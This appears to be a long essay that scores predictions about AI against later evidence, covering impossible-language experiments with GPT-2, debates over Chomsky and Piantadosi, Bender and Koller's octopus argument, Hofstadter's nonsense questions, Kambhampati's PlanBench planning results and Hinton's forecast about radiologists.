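In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues ran the first large test on transformers. They made about a dozen artificial languages from about 100 million words of English text, each by applying a different rule to every sentence. For each language, they trained small GPT-2 models from scratch five times, with different random starting points, and compared them with models trained on ordinary English or a close equivalent.

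They measured how well each model predicted new sentences in its own language, using a score called perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so a lower score means it has learned the language better.

The table shows several of the alterations. GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into three tokens ("books", "he" and "lf"), so the shuffled versions break up the word.

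| Rule | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." becomes | Result compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans | Hardest to learn |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he | Next hardest |
| A fixed order within each group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf | Slightly harder |
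| All even-numbered tokens, then all odd-numbered ones | He his messy he . cleans very books lf | Slightly harder |
| The whole sentence backwards | . lf he books messy very his cleans He | Only a little harder |
| The verb's ending moves four words to the right | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . | Almost the same |

The last rule is the closest to what linguists mean by an impossible language, so the researchers examined it more carefully. They compared it with a control in which the marker S comes directly after the verb, and measured each model's surprisal at the marker, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The control model had the lowest surprisal throughout training. The counting models also learned to predict where the marker goes, though less well.

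In a final experiment, Kallini and colleagues replaced part of a model's internal activity for a singular subject with the activity for a plural one, and checked whether the model then predicted a plural marker. Every model had learned to carry the subject's number forward to where the marker was due, but the control model learned to do so earlier. They concluded that GPT-2 does not learn impossible languages as well as natural ones, which contradicts the essay.

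### Critics who read the same evidence the other way

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that GPT-2's failures on the languages at the bottom of that table are not evidence about universal grammar. A random order has no structure to learn, so every learner must fail. A fixed order for each sentence length requires the model to learn a separate arbitrary language for each length, which would be hard for any learner. GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English, including a partly reversed one based on their own 2020 design, and they count this as evidence for Chomsky.

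Hunter objects that the control and counting languages differ in distance as well as in the kind of rule, since the marker is next to the verb in the control language and four words away in the counting language. Chomsky's claim is about counting rules compared with rules that depend on phrases. A fair comparison would use a language that puts the marker after the verb's object, as in "He clean the bookshelf S with glee", where the distance varies with the length of the object. Until someone makes that comparison, a small advantage for the control may mean only that GPT-2 learns a rule more easily when the marker is close to the verb.

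Later experiments have not settled the matter. *Anything Goes?* (2025) repeated the shuffling tests with a tenth of the text and got exactly the same ranking of languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) tested six alterations in each of nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. The natural version was easier for GPT-2 in 28 of the 54 comparisons, and chance would give 27 on average. Natural text was easier than text with neighbouring tokens swapped in eight of the nine languages, but fully reversed text was easier than natural text in seven. Unaltered Russian and Italian were harder than every altered version of the other languages.

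The total of 28 gives equal weight to tiny and large differences, and in most cases the two learning curves nearly coincided. Ziv and colleagues also split text into tokens differently and used a different training schedule, and they acknowledge that these choices could have changed the outcome. They reasonably add that a theory of human language should not depend on such settings. The possible effect of these settings weakens confident conclusions on either side.

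Two experiments from 2026 show how unstable the results are. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 reached a training loss of 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a version with an artificial rule for negation, and 1.81 on reversed text. The gap for reversed text is large, whereas reversal had made little difference to Kallini's models. The paper had predicted no difference, and the experiment used only one model per condition, so chance could explain part of the gap. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) used Kallini's method, and in one set of comparisons natural language was not the easier one to learn. The paper attributes this to the transformer's ability to handle long-distance connections.

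Information locality is a simpler explanation that fits most of the pattern. In human languages, words that help to predict one another tend to be close together, and GPT-2 learns best when they are. Shuffling a sentence scatters those words, while reversing it keeps neighbouring words together. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which models did worse on artificial languages when the next symbol was harder to predict from the few before it, even though the languages' overall unpredictability was held constant. Kallini and colleagues had already suggested this explanation, and noted that people may share the preference because they process speech one word at a time.

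GPT-2 and human learners may therefore share a preference for connections between nearby words, but nobody has shown that GPT-2 shares the resistance to counting rules that Chomsky attributes to people. GPT-2 is also far smaller than current models, and very few researchers could afford to train a leading model from scratch on scrambled text.

Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily is partly right. It is literally false, because GPT-2 learned some impossible languages far less well than English. But most of the evidence from small models fits a narrower claim, that such models have no special resistance to the rules linguists regard as impossible. The decisive comparison, between rules based on counting and rules based on phrases, is still missing.

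### Do language models refute Chomsky?

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that language models have learned the structure of language well enough to count as genuine theories of it, and that they did so without an inborn grammar. He concludes that their success undermines the strong claims of generative linguists, who follow Chomsky, that people need such a grammar. In the 2023 preprint he wrote that it undermines "virtually every strong claim" for innateness, but he dropped "virtually every" from the published abstract.

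The traditional objection to the claim that language models have learned the structure of language goes back to Chomsky's 1957 book *Syntactic Structures*. It holds that simple statistical models could not tell a grammatical but unlikely sentence, such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", from a jumble of words. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but reject the inference that a program trained on strings of words can represent only strings of words. They point out that people learn language from sounds and still represent more than sounds.

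They also cite a test of the question rule described above. In 2018, recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a shortcut based on word order. In 2025, other researchers used the same training data with a more realistic objective, and the network learned the rule based on phrases. The 2025 result is direct evidence against the idea that statistical learning is bound to miss such rules.

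Katzir (2023), in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*, argues that learning language does not make a model a theory of language in the human mind. According to Ziv and colleagues, he and Danny Fox have since identified two distinctions that the models do not capture. The first is between what speakers know and what they manage to do. For example, a sentence with five clauses nested inside one another is grammatical, though hardly anyone can follow it. The second is between whether a sentence is correct and how likely it is. A language model gives a sentence a single probability, which can be low because the sentence is ungrammatical, because its content is strange or because it contains rare words.

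A defender can answer the point about likelihood by comparing pairs of sentences that differ only in grammar. This works for many constructions, but the researcher has to know the grammar to build the pairs. Futrell and Mahowald, who defend the models in much of this debate, agree that the models have not explained human language as well as linguistic theory has. Their claim is more modest than Piantadosi's. They want to use the models as biologists use laboratory animals, to suggest hypotheses about people.

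The models did largely start without an inborn grammar, since nobody built universal grammar into GPT-3. But every learner has some biases, and transformers are biased toward nearby connections. The models therefore show only that a bias specific to language may not be necessary, not that language can be learned without any bias.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) defends innateness in children on the grounds that they become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than the models read. If a child hears 30 million words in its first few years, the 10 trillion tokens that LeCun gave for a large model are about 300,000 times as many. A learner with that much data may not need the innate help that a child needs. Chomsky's essay was also right that the models take in far more data than children do, but its figure of "hundreds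 of terabytes" is about ten or more times LeCun's estimate for 2024.

Results from small models weaken this reply but don't refute it. Kallini's GPT-2 models learned a good deal of English grammar from about 100 million words, roughly three times the child's total in this example. But their English was far worse than a chatbot's, and Piantadosi's argument is persuasive because of chatbots' fluency.

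Some generative linguists have accepted part of his case. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, called the attack "ruthless" and wrote that generative linguists deserve it. He agrees that there is evidence against the "poverty of the stimulus", the argument that children hear too little to learn grammar without inborn help. He also criticises his colleagues' loose idea of what makes a theory simple. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, thinks a lack of rigour has little to do with the field's crisis and blames its limited social ambitions.

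The word "refute" in Piantadosi's title is too strong. Language models are good evidence against the claim that no number of examples is enough to learn grammar without an inborn universal grammar. They are weak evidence about how children learn it, because no model has reached a child's fluency from the input a child gets. Neither Piantadosi's paper nor the essay specifies a result that would be grounds for abandoning its position.

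### What no test score settles

A commenter on Aaronson's post argued that Chomsky's essay is about a system's capacities, not its output, and that ChatGPT only seems to interpret a sentence. Aaronson replied that, by that reasoning, the models used by millions of programmers only seem to write working code. The two sides disagree about whether an explanation has to come from a certain kind of mind, in which case a correct answer doesn't prove that a model has explained anything. If an explanation is a kind of output, people can grade it, and models already produce good ones.

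Research on the internal workings of models can narrow this gap a little. For example, the experiment that swapped singular and plural subjects showed that GPT-2 uses information about the subject to choose the marker. But two people who agree on every experimental result can still disagree about whether such a mechanism is enough for "thinking".

The essay appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper, who valued bold theories over safe ones. Popper also held that a scientific theory must rule something out. The claim that these programs lack "true intelligence" is compatible with any answer a program could give, so it cannot be scored as a prediction.

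In the passage on morality, Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. It listed arguments on both sides and said that, as an AI, it had no personal perspective. Chomsky and his co-authors took this as evidence that such programs are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint". Yet they had just written that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what it could say on controversial topics. Aaronson made the same point, writing that OpenAI chose to impose this neutrality through reinforcement learning because ChatGPT is a consumer product. The exchange fairly shows how ChatGPT behaved in early 2023, but it is not evidence of a permanent limit on language models.

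Other remarks in the essay are also out of date. It described the programs as useful in "some narrow domains", such as helping with computer programming or finding rhymes for light verse, and ended by citing their "linguistic incompetence". Programming is now one of the main uses of language models, and few linguists would call the current ones incompetent in English.

The essay's only real forecast is about artificial general intelligence. Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that it may arrive one day, but that it "will not" and "cannot" do so while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field. They set no deadline and did not say how different a program can be from ChatGPT and still count as similar. Under the definition of a language model proposed for LeCun's claims, which includes reasoning models and models with tools, the forecast is **not yet due**.

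## Claims about meaning and planning by Bender, Hofstadter and Kambhampati

Chomsky and his co-authors left readers to try the examples in their essay, but Emily Bender, Douglas Hofstadter and Subbarao Kambhampati ran some tests themselves. Bender and Alexander Koller ended a theoretical paper with two prompts they had given to a model. Hofstadter published his questions with the answers he got, and a year later he said publicly that his beliefs about AI were collapsing. Kambhampati's group built a benchmark and then had to decide what to call the models that began to pass it.

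### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined form as whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They defined meaning as a set of pairs, each linking an expression to a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to achieve by using the expression. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller concluded that a learner who sees nothing else cannot work out the pairs.

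They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying as B. It handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from the couple of sticks she has, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

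One objection is that the octopus has read the small talk of two people, while a language model has read a large share of what people have written, including a great deal about bears. Bender and Koller replied that the amount of text does not matter, because people always have new things to say, and an octopus without understanding would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But this assumes that a learner must either understand or memorise. A model might also generalise from patterns in text to messages it has never seen, without grasping meaning in their sense. How far such generalisation can go is an empirical question, and since 2020 it has gone much further than the story suggests.

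No result of this kind refutes the thesis itself. Julian Michael, a researcher in language processing, noted in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) that the scenarios are "illustrative, not diagnostic". Some programs had learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, one consequence might be that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone can respond the same way to success on any other task, so the thesis about meaning, like Chomsky's claim about explanation, **cannot be scored**.

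### What the appendix predicted

In the paper's appendix, Bender and Koller tried the bear story on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One answer was that A should punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was that she should strap the sticks to her chest. They then gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" to continue. Four of its five continuations gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and none gave eight. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". They used "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings, so this was also a forecast about future models.

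The prediction had failed before Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3, which had then been trained only to predict the next token. Given some worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in the test right, and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found fewer than 1% of them, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers.

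The forecast was **wrong**. GPT-3 got only about 9% of five-digit additions right, which gives some support to reading the sum as standing for arithmetic in general, but the problem they printed has one-digit numbers. The forecast also did not follow from the thesis, since text in which "eight" follows "three plus five equals" is common, and predicting it requires no access to communicative intent. Its failure is therefore very weak evidence against the thesis.

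The bear prediction is harder to score. Current chatbots give usable advice, such as not running and holding the sticks up to look bigger. But developers have fine-tuned them on chosen answers and human ratings, and Bender and Koller allowed that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from training data that specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. A fair test would use a base model, with a different animal and different equipment because the original prompt has been on the web since 2020. There seems to be no published test of this kind, so the prediction remains unsettled.

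Their prediction about the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart, has a similar problem. They wrote that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), people who chatted for five minutes judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human 67% of the time. GPT-4's training involved more than string prediction, however, and Bender and Koller never stated how long a sufficiently sensitive conversation would be, so they could respond to any pass by asking for a longer one.

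The 2020 thesis applies only to language models as precisely defined, which limits both how much the successes of chatbots count against it and what it can show about them. Bender's statements about current products go further. In undated slides on generative AI, she describes it as "Not 'AI', and definitely not 'AGI'". In *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she calls language models "synthetic text extruding machines". She may be right that no intent lies behind the text, but the octopus argument does not establish this for a model that has also learned from images, human ratings and the results of running code. In 2020 she and Koller wrote that a system could "conceivably" learn meaning from such additions, to the extent that they reflect what people intend.

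### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In his June 2022 essay for *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter published nine questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked one system, GPT-3. It answered that fried eggs eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time on October 13, 2017. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 "has no idea that it has no idea" what it is saying. He thought people missed this because they usually ask questions whose answers are in public text.

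Within days, rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, published *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*. The new prompt told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense and to answer normally if it was about something that had actually happened. The user flipped a coin each time to choose between a nonsense question and a real one, and reported the first and only attempt in full. GPT-3 reliably told them apart. The user also noted that a Sudanese refugee nearly walked across the English Channel in 2015, through the tunnel, so Hofstadter's question about the record for walking across it was not complete nonsense.

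The trick was two years old. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* credits it to Nick Cammarata of OpenAI and concludes that a test can prove that GPT-3 has an ability but never that it lacks one, because a slightly different prompt may work much better. A scorer should therefore treat a failure on one prompt as evidence about that prompt.

Ernest Davis, who had written the grape juice story with Gary Marcus, suspected that the new prompt only separated ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) added a third permitted answer, "I don't know", and asked questions that were sensible but odd. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when he asked whether there were any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, and "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance in a very small sample but was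 "certainly not reliable".

A commenter on the LessWrong post explained why the hint makes the task so much easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so suppose that GPT-3 starts with a chance of 1 in 10,000 that a question is nonsense. To reach 80%, the wording has to multiply the odds by

(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (1 ÷ 9,999) ≈ 40,000

If a warning in the prompt that some questions will be nonsense raises the starting chance to one in three, the odds need to rise only by a factor of 8. Crude clues, such as "Obama" appearing in the same sentence as "prime number", could be enough for that. The replies therefore show that GPT-3 had some information about what makes sense, but much less than a person who needs no warning.

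Hofstadter's claim about GPT-3 was **partly right**. GPT-3 did produce confident nonsense when the prompt gave no warning. But its results with the changed prompt refute the claim if it means that GPT-3 had no information at all for telling sense from nonsense.

### Nonsense questions since GPT-3

Another comment under the same post reported that ChatGPT, released that November, handled such questions without the special prompt. By then the published examples were little use as a test, and newer ones have been harder for models. Arena, a company that ranks models, describes a benchmark of 100 nonsense questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, tried on more than 80 models. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted the nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models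 began to challenge it more than 70% of the time. Arena concluded that developers can train a model to spot nonsense, and that size or reasoning alone is not enough.

Failures also remain in newer models. In May 2026 the benchmark's creator, petergpt, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model in *BullshitBench v2*. On an earlier set of 55 questions, the model clearly rejected 8, partly challenged 20 and accepted 27. On the newer set of 100, it clearly rejected 34 and partly challenged 39. One of the three language models that grade the answers is a Claude model, which is a reason for some caution about Claude's lead.

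More careful studies have since returned to the argument over the prompt. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between detecting a faulty scientific question when asked about faults and objecting to it unprompted, and finds that models often fail to object. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, with one valid and one physically impossible problem in each pair. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. Yang and Wang then gave four models a prompt that offered "flawed" as an answer. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. Davis had found the same tradeoff in 2022, when a hint that made GPT-3 better at spotting nonsense also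 made it dismiss sensible questions.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter's essay contained only one forecast. He wrote that a system that knows itself as well as people know themselves was "at least decades away", but asked readers not to hold him to this and admitted that his record of predicting the future was unimpressive. He also left open the possibility that systems combining language with sight, hearing and action might eventually recognise absurd questions.

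A year later, in a podcast interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Programs had overturned that belief by beating the best players at chess and Go, translating, answering hard questions and writing poetry. In a language model, signals pass through the network in only one direction for each token, and he "would never have thought that deep thinking could come out" of such a design. Readers of the transcript pointed out that the model also takes its own earlier output as input for each new token, which creates a loop through the text. That summer he gave another reason for changing his mind. He regards finding the essence of a situation, usually by analogy, as the core of intelligence, and he thought AI now did this all the time.

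Hofstadter said he could not tell how soon AI might eclipse people. Part of him thought five years, part of him twenty, and part of him had no idea. He added that models such as GPT-4 seemed to have something that deserves the word "I".

Hofstadter kept some of his doubts. In July 2023, as The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reported, he examined a text in which GPT-4 explained, in his voice, why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called it "a travesty from top to bottom". He later wrote to a reader who believed that language models had become conscious, in a letter that Marcus reprinted in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*. Hofstadter found the model-written passages in dozens of such emails "empty and flat". He changed his mind firmly about how fast AI was advancing, but he has moved back towards his 2022 position on whether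 anyone is "there" behind the words.

Hofstadter's change of mind affects how to score a forecast with a distant deadline, but not the verdict on GPT-3, because that claim was about one system in 2022. Forecasting tournaments commonly average the Brier score over the whole time a question is open, using the forecaster's current probability each day. Hofstadter gave no probabilities, but suppose he had given AI a 5% chance of overtaking people by June 2043 and raised it to 50% after a year.

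| Average Brier score, June 2022 to June 2043 | AI overtakes people by the deadline | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 5% throughout | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| Moves to 50% after one year | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Whether Hofstadter's change of mind counts in his favor depends on whether he was right to worry. His forecasts are not yet due, and the earliest, his five-year guess, runs out in mid-2028.

### Stacking blocks

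Kambhampati's group built the benchmark *PlanBench* (2022) to test whether language models can plan. It mainly uses problems about stacking blocks. The prompt, reproduced in *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024), lists the possible actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack) and rules such as moving only one block at a time. If a red block is on a blue one and the goal is the reverse, the plan is to unstack the red block, put it down, pick up the blue one and stack it on the red one. A program can check any plan step by step, so nobody has to judge the answers.

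The problems are small. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they use at most five blocks, and the shortest plan usually takes eight steps or fewer. In a preliminary test, people found the shortest plan 70% of the time.

Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same problems but changes the words, so that picking up a block becomes something like "attack". Another version uses random strings. These changes don't affect an ordinary planning program, which uses only the structure of the rules, but a language model that relies on familiar text about blocks should do much worse.

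GPT-4 solved roughly a third of the ordinary problems, far more than earlier models, but very few of the disguised ones. The May 2023 version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reported two scores for the disguised problems with one worked example in the prompt, 17 and 1 out of 600. In February 2024 Kambhampati and his colleagues concluded more generally that language models of this kind cannot plan, or check their own plans, by themselves. They recommended using a language model to suggest plans and separate programs to check them.

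OpenAI released o1 that September, and Kambhampati's group tested it within days. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), where LRM means large reasoning model, o1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary problems. It solved 247 of 600 disguised problems when given one worked example, and 224 of 600 problems disguised with random strings when given no example. Those scores were far higher than any before them, but still poor compared with Fast Downward, a conventional planner that solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took about 82 seconds per problem on the first disguised set and 111 on the random-string set.

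### Results for models of 2025 and 2026

PlanBench has become too easy to separate the best models, and its problems are old enough to be in training data. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight fields, including block problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table shows how many problems each system solved and covers models up to early 2026.

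| System | Trained to reason at length? | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | – | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and Seipp helped write Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious reason to favor the models that beat it. In the comparison, the planners had 30 minutes and a modest amount of memory for each problem.

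Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the eight fields even with every name replaced, which suggests that its training data helped it. But with random names it solved seven fewer problems in those four fields and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, so familiarity does not explain its score. It was still weak in some fields, solving only 16 of 45 problems about planning for planetary rovers, where the conventional planners solved 28 to 34.

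### When Kambhampati drew the line

Kambhampati's group separates "vanilla" language models, which it defines as large transformers fine-tuned with human feedback, from reasoning models such as o1. If this distinction applies to the February 2024 claim, the claim has held up very well. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved none of the problems with random names.

The group introduced the separate name for models trained to reason after the results began to change, in the same paper that reported o1's scores. Its 2022 and 2023 papers and its claim of February 2024 were about language models, with no exception for those trained to reason. Its earlier wording also varied. A 2022 workshop paper on the benchmark was titled *Large language models still can't plan*, which did not limit the claim to particular models. The *PlanBench* paper was more cautious, describing the models as ineffective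 "as of right now" and offering the benchmark as "a useful marker of progress".

Part of the distinction does go back further. Kambhampati had long attributed the failures to language models retrieving approximate matches from their training text, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a real change in method. OpenAI also presented o1 as a new kind of model. But o1 is still a transformer that generates one token at a time, and it counts as a language model under the definition proposed for LeCun's claims. Under that definition, LeCun was also wrong to say in March 2024 that such models "certainly can't plan".

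The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves is **partly right**. It is right if it covers only the models that existed when Kambhampati made it, but wrong if "language model" includes reasoning models. If "cannot" means 90% to 99% confidence, the Brier score is at most 0.01 on the narrow reading and at least 0.81 on the broad one, so the score depends almost entirely on a definition that he gave seven months late.

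A narrowed claim should count as a new forecast from the day the author states it. The new version, from September 2024, is that approximate retrieval alone cannot solve planning "generally and robustly". It will be difficult to refute, because anyone can say that a model that plans well must be doing more than retrieving. The group's practical advice to check a language model's plans with a separate program has held up better, because the plans still aren't guaranteed to be valid and checking them takes very little computation.

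### Which record is easiest to score

Kambhampati's claims are the easiest of the three to check. He published his problems before the models that could solve them existed, a program decides whether an answer is correct, and there are scores from people and from a conventional planner for comparison. His group also reported the result that damaged its own claim, and other researchers could repeat the test on harder problems without relying on his definition of planning. Hofstadter was franker about being wrong, but he left only nine questions and a few hedged remarks to score. Bender and Koller's one testable forecast about every pure language model is a single sentence in an appendix. However, PlanBench did not specify a score at which Kambhampati would agree that a language model can plan, so when o1 solved 41% of the disguised problems, both sides could cite the result as support.

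## Hinton's prediction that AI would outdo radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists concerned neural networks that recognise images, not language models, and he expected too much of them. It belongs beside the sceptics' predictions because anyone who holds Marcus or LeCun to their exact words has to treat an enthusiast the same way. This case does not test Hinton's later warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

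Unlike a forecast that something will never happen, a forecast that it will happen by a certain date can come true on any day before the deadline but can't be refuted until the deadline passes. People began calling Hinton's forecast a failure long before the later of his two deadlines.

### The statement in Toronto

Hinton spoke on October 27, 2016, at a machine learning conference that the Creative Destruction Lab held at the University of Toronto's business school. The podcast Data Skeptic quoted him the following year as saying that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years. He added that it might take ten years, but that "we've got plenty of radiologists already", as The New Republic quotes him. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not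 yet looked down.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on the panel objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. He distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on much outside Hinton's expertise. That advice makes sense only if hospitals were going to need fewer radiologists, a forecast Hinton left unstated.

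| Part | Strict reading | Charitable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI by itself reads the whole range of scans better than radiologists. | AI by itself does better on some important kinds of scan. |
| Employment (implied) | The number of working radiologists falls. | Demand for radiologists falls, even if the number has not yet done so. |
| Advice | It loses its justification if hospitals need the people who started training after 2016. | The same |

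Hinton allowed that it "might be ten" years, so the deadline for every part of his prediction is October 27, 2026, and a scorer can now judge all of them. His remarks at the time give some support to the charitable reading of the capability forecast. In a magazine interview that a reader copied to a forum on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, he made the same prediction and mentioned that companies had already developed deep learning systems for breast and heart imaging.

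### One finding at a time

Programs beat radiologists at single tasks well before the deadline. In January 2020 a team from Google reported in *Nature* that its program judged 500 old screening mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, more accurately than any of six American radiologists. The best evidence from actual screening comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram.

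In January 2026 Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They had randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either ordinary double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, a program assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and which the readers may have missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. That difference could easily be due to chance. But the researchers designed the trial to check that AI was not much worse, and they decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The top of the confidence interval was 18% higher, so AI narrowly passed.

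The other results were clearer. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers at screening, while those without it caught 73.8%, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. An earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' screen-reading work by 44% (summarised in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

The MASAI result is good news for screening but weaker support for Hinton's prediction than it looks. The trial compared radiologists with and without AI, and a radiologist still read every scan. It is evidence that a program can take over most of the second reader's work, but it did not test the program alone.

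Radiologists read a screening mammogram mainly to look for signs of cancer, but in a chest CT they have to notice anything from a cracked rib to a tumour that nobody suspected. According to Gans, who draws on an article by Deena Mousa, most radiology AI programs detect a single condition in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them and know which to run.

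Running all of them on every scan would not solve the problem, because false alarms accumulate. Suppose a hospital runs 50 such programs on each scan, and each wrongly flags 1.5% of healthy patients. If their errors are independent, only 0.985^50, or about 47%, of healthy patients would get no false alarm. A person would have to recheck the scans of the other 53%.

### Hard cases and general models

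A general model such as GPT-5 accepts any image and can name any condition, so it doesn't require a separate program for each disease. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on 50 difficult cases (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays). Two experienced radiologists chose cases with one unambiguous diagnosis, and a reverse image search found no copies in public datasets, which lowers the risk that the models had seen the cases in training. Four qualified radiologists, four trainees and the models each had to give one specific diagnosis per case. An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point.

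The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. GPT-5 came top of the models with 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

In November 2025 the same laboratory tested a newer Google model on the same cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports that Gemini scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the developer interface. The gain over GPT-5 is large, but the comparison with trainees is doubtful. The September paper breaks down the trainees' scores by type of scan, with 53% on X-rays, 57% on CT and 58% on MRI, and no weighting of those figures can produce their overall score of 45%. If the breakdown is correct, the trainees scored about 56%, and Gemini only matched them.

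The laboratory released a second version in 2026, with 200 cases and a different scoring method. As The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains, each reader, human or AI, rates their confidence from 0 to 4. Like the Brier score, the method penalizes confident mistakes, which lose as many points as confident correct answers earn. Answering "I don't know" loses none. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close behind the radiologists.

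Both versions consist of cases chosen for their difficulty, so they are a poor guide to ordinary days, when most scans are normal or show something common. But they test the ability that the single-finding programs lack, and radiologists were still better at it a few months before Hinton's deadline.

The capability forecast was **partly right**. Within ten years deep learning did better than radiologists on some kinds of scan, but not across the range of scans they read. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists depended on the broader claim, because a program that finds breast cancer doesn't remove the need for people who can read other scans. If "completely obvious" means 95% to 99%, the broad claim has a Brier score between 0.90 and 0.98 at the ten-year mark. His hedge about timing improves his score only for the earlier date. A forecaster who said 70% by 2021 and 95% by 2026 would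 score 0.49 for the first date and 0.90 for the second.

### What happened to the profession

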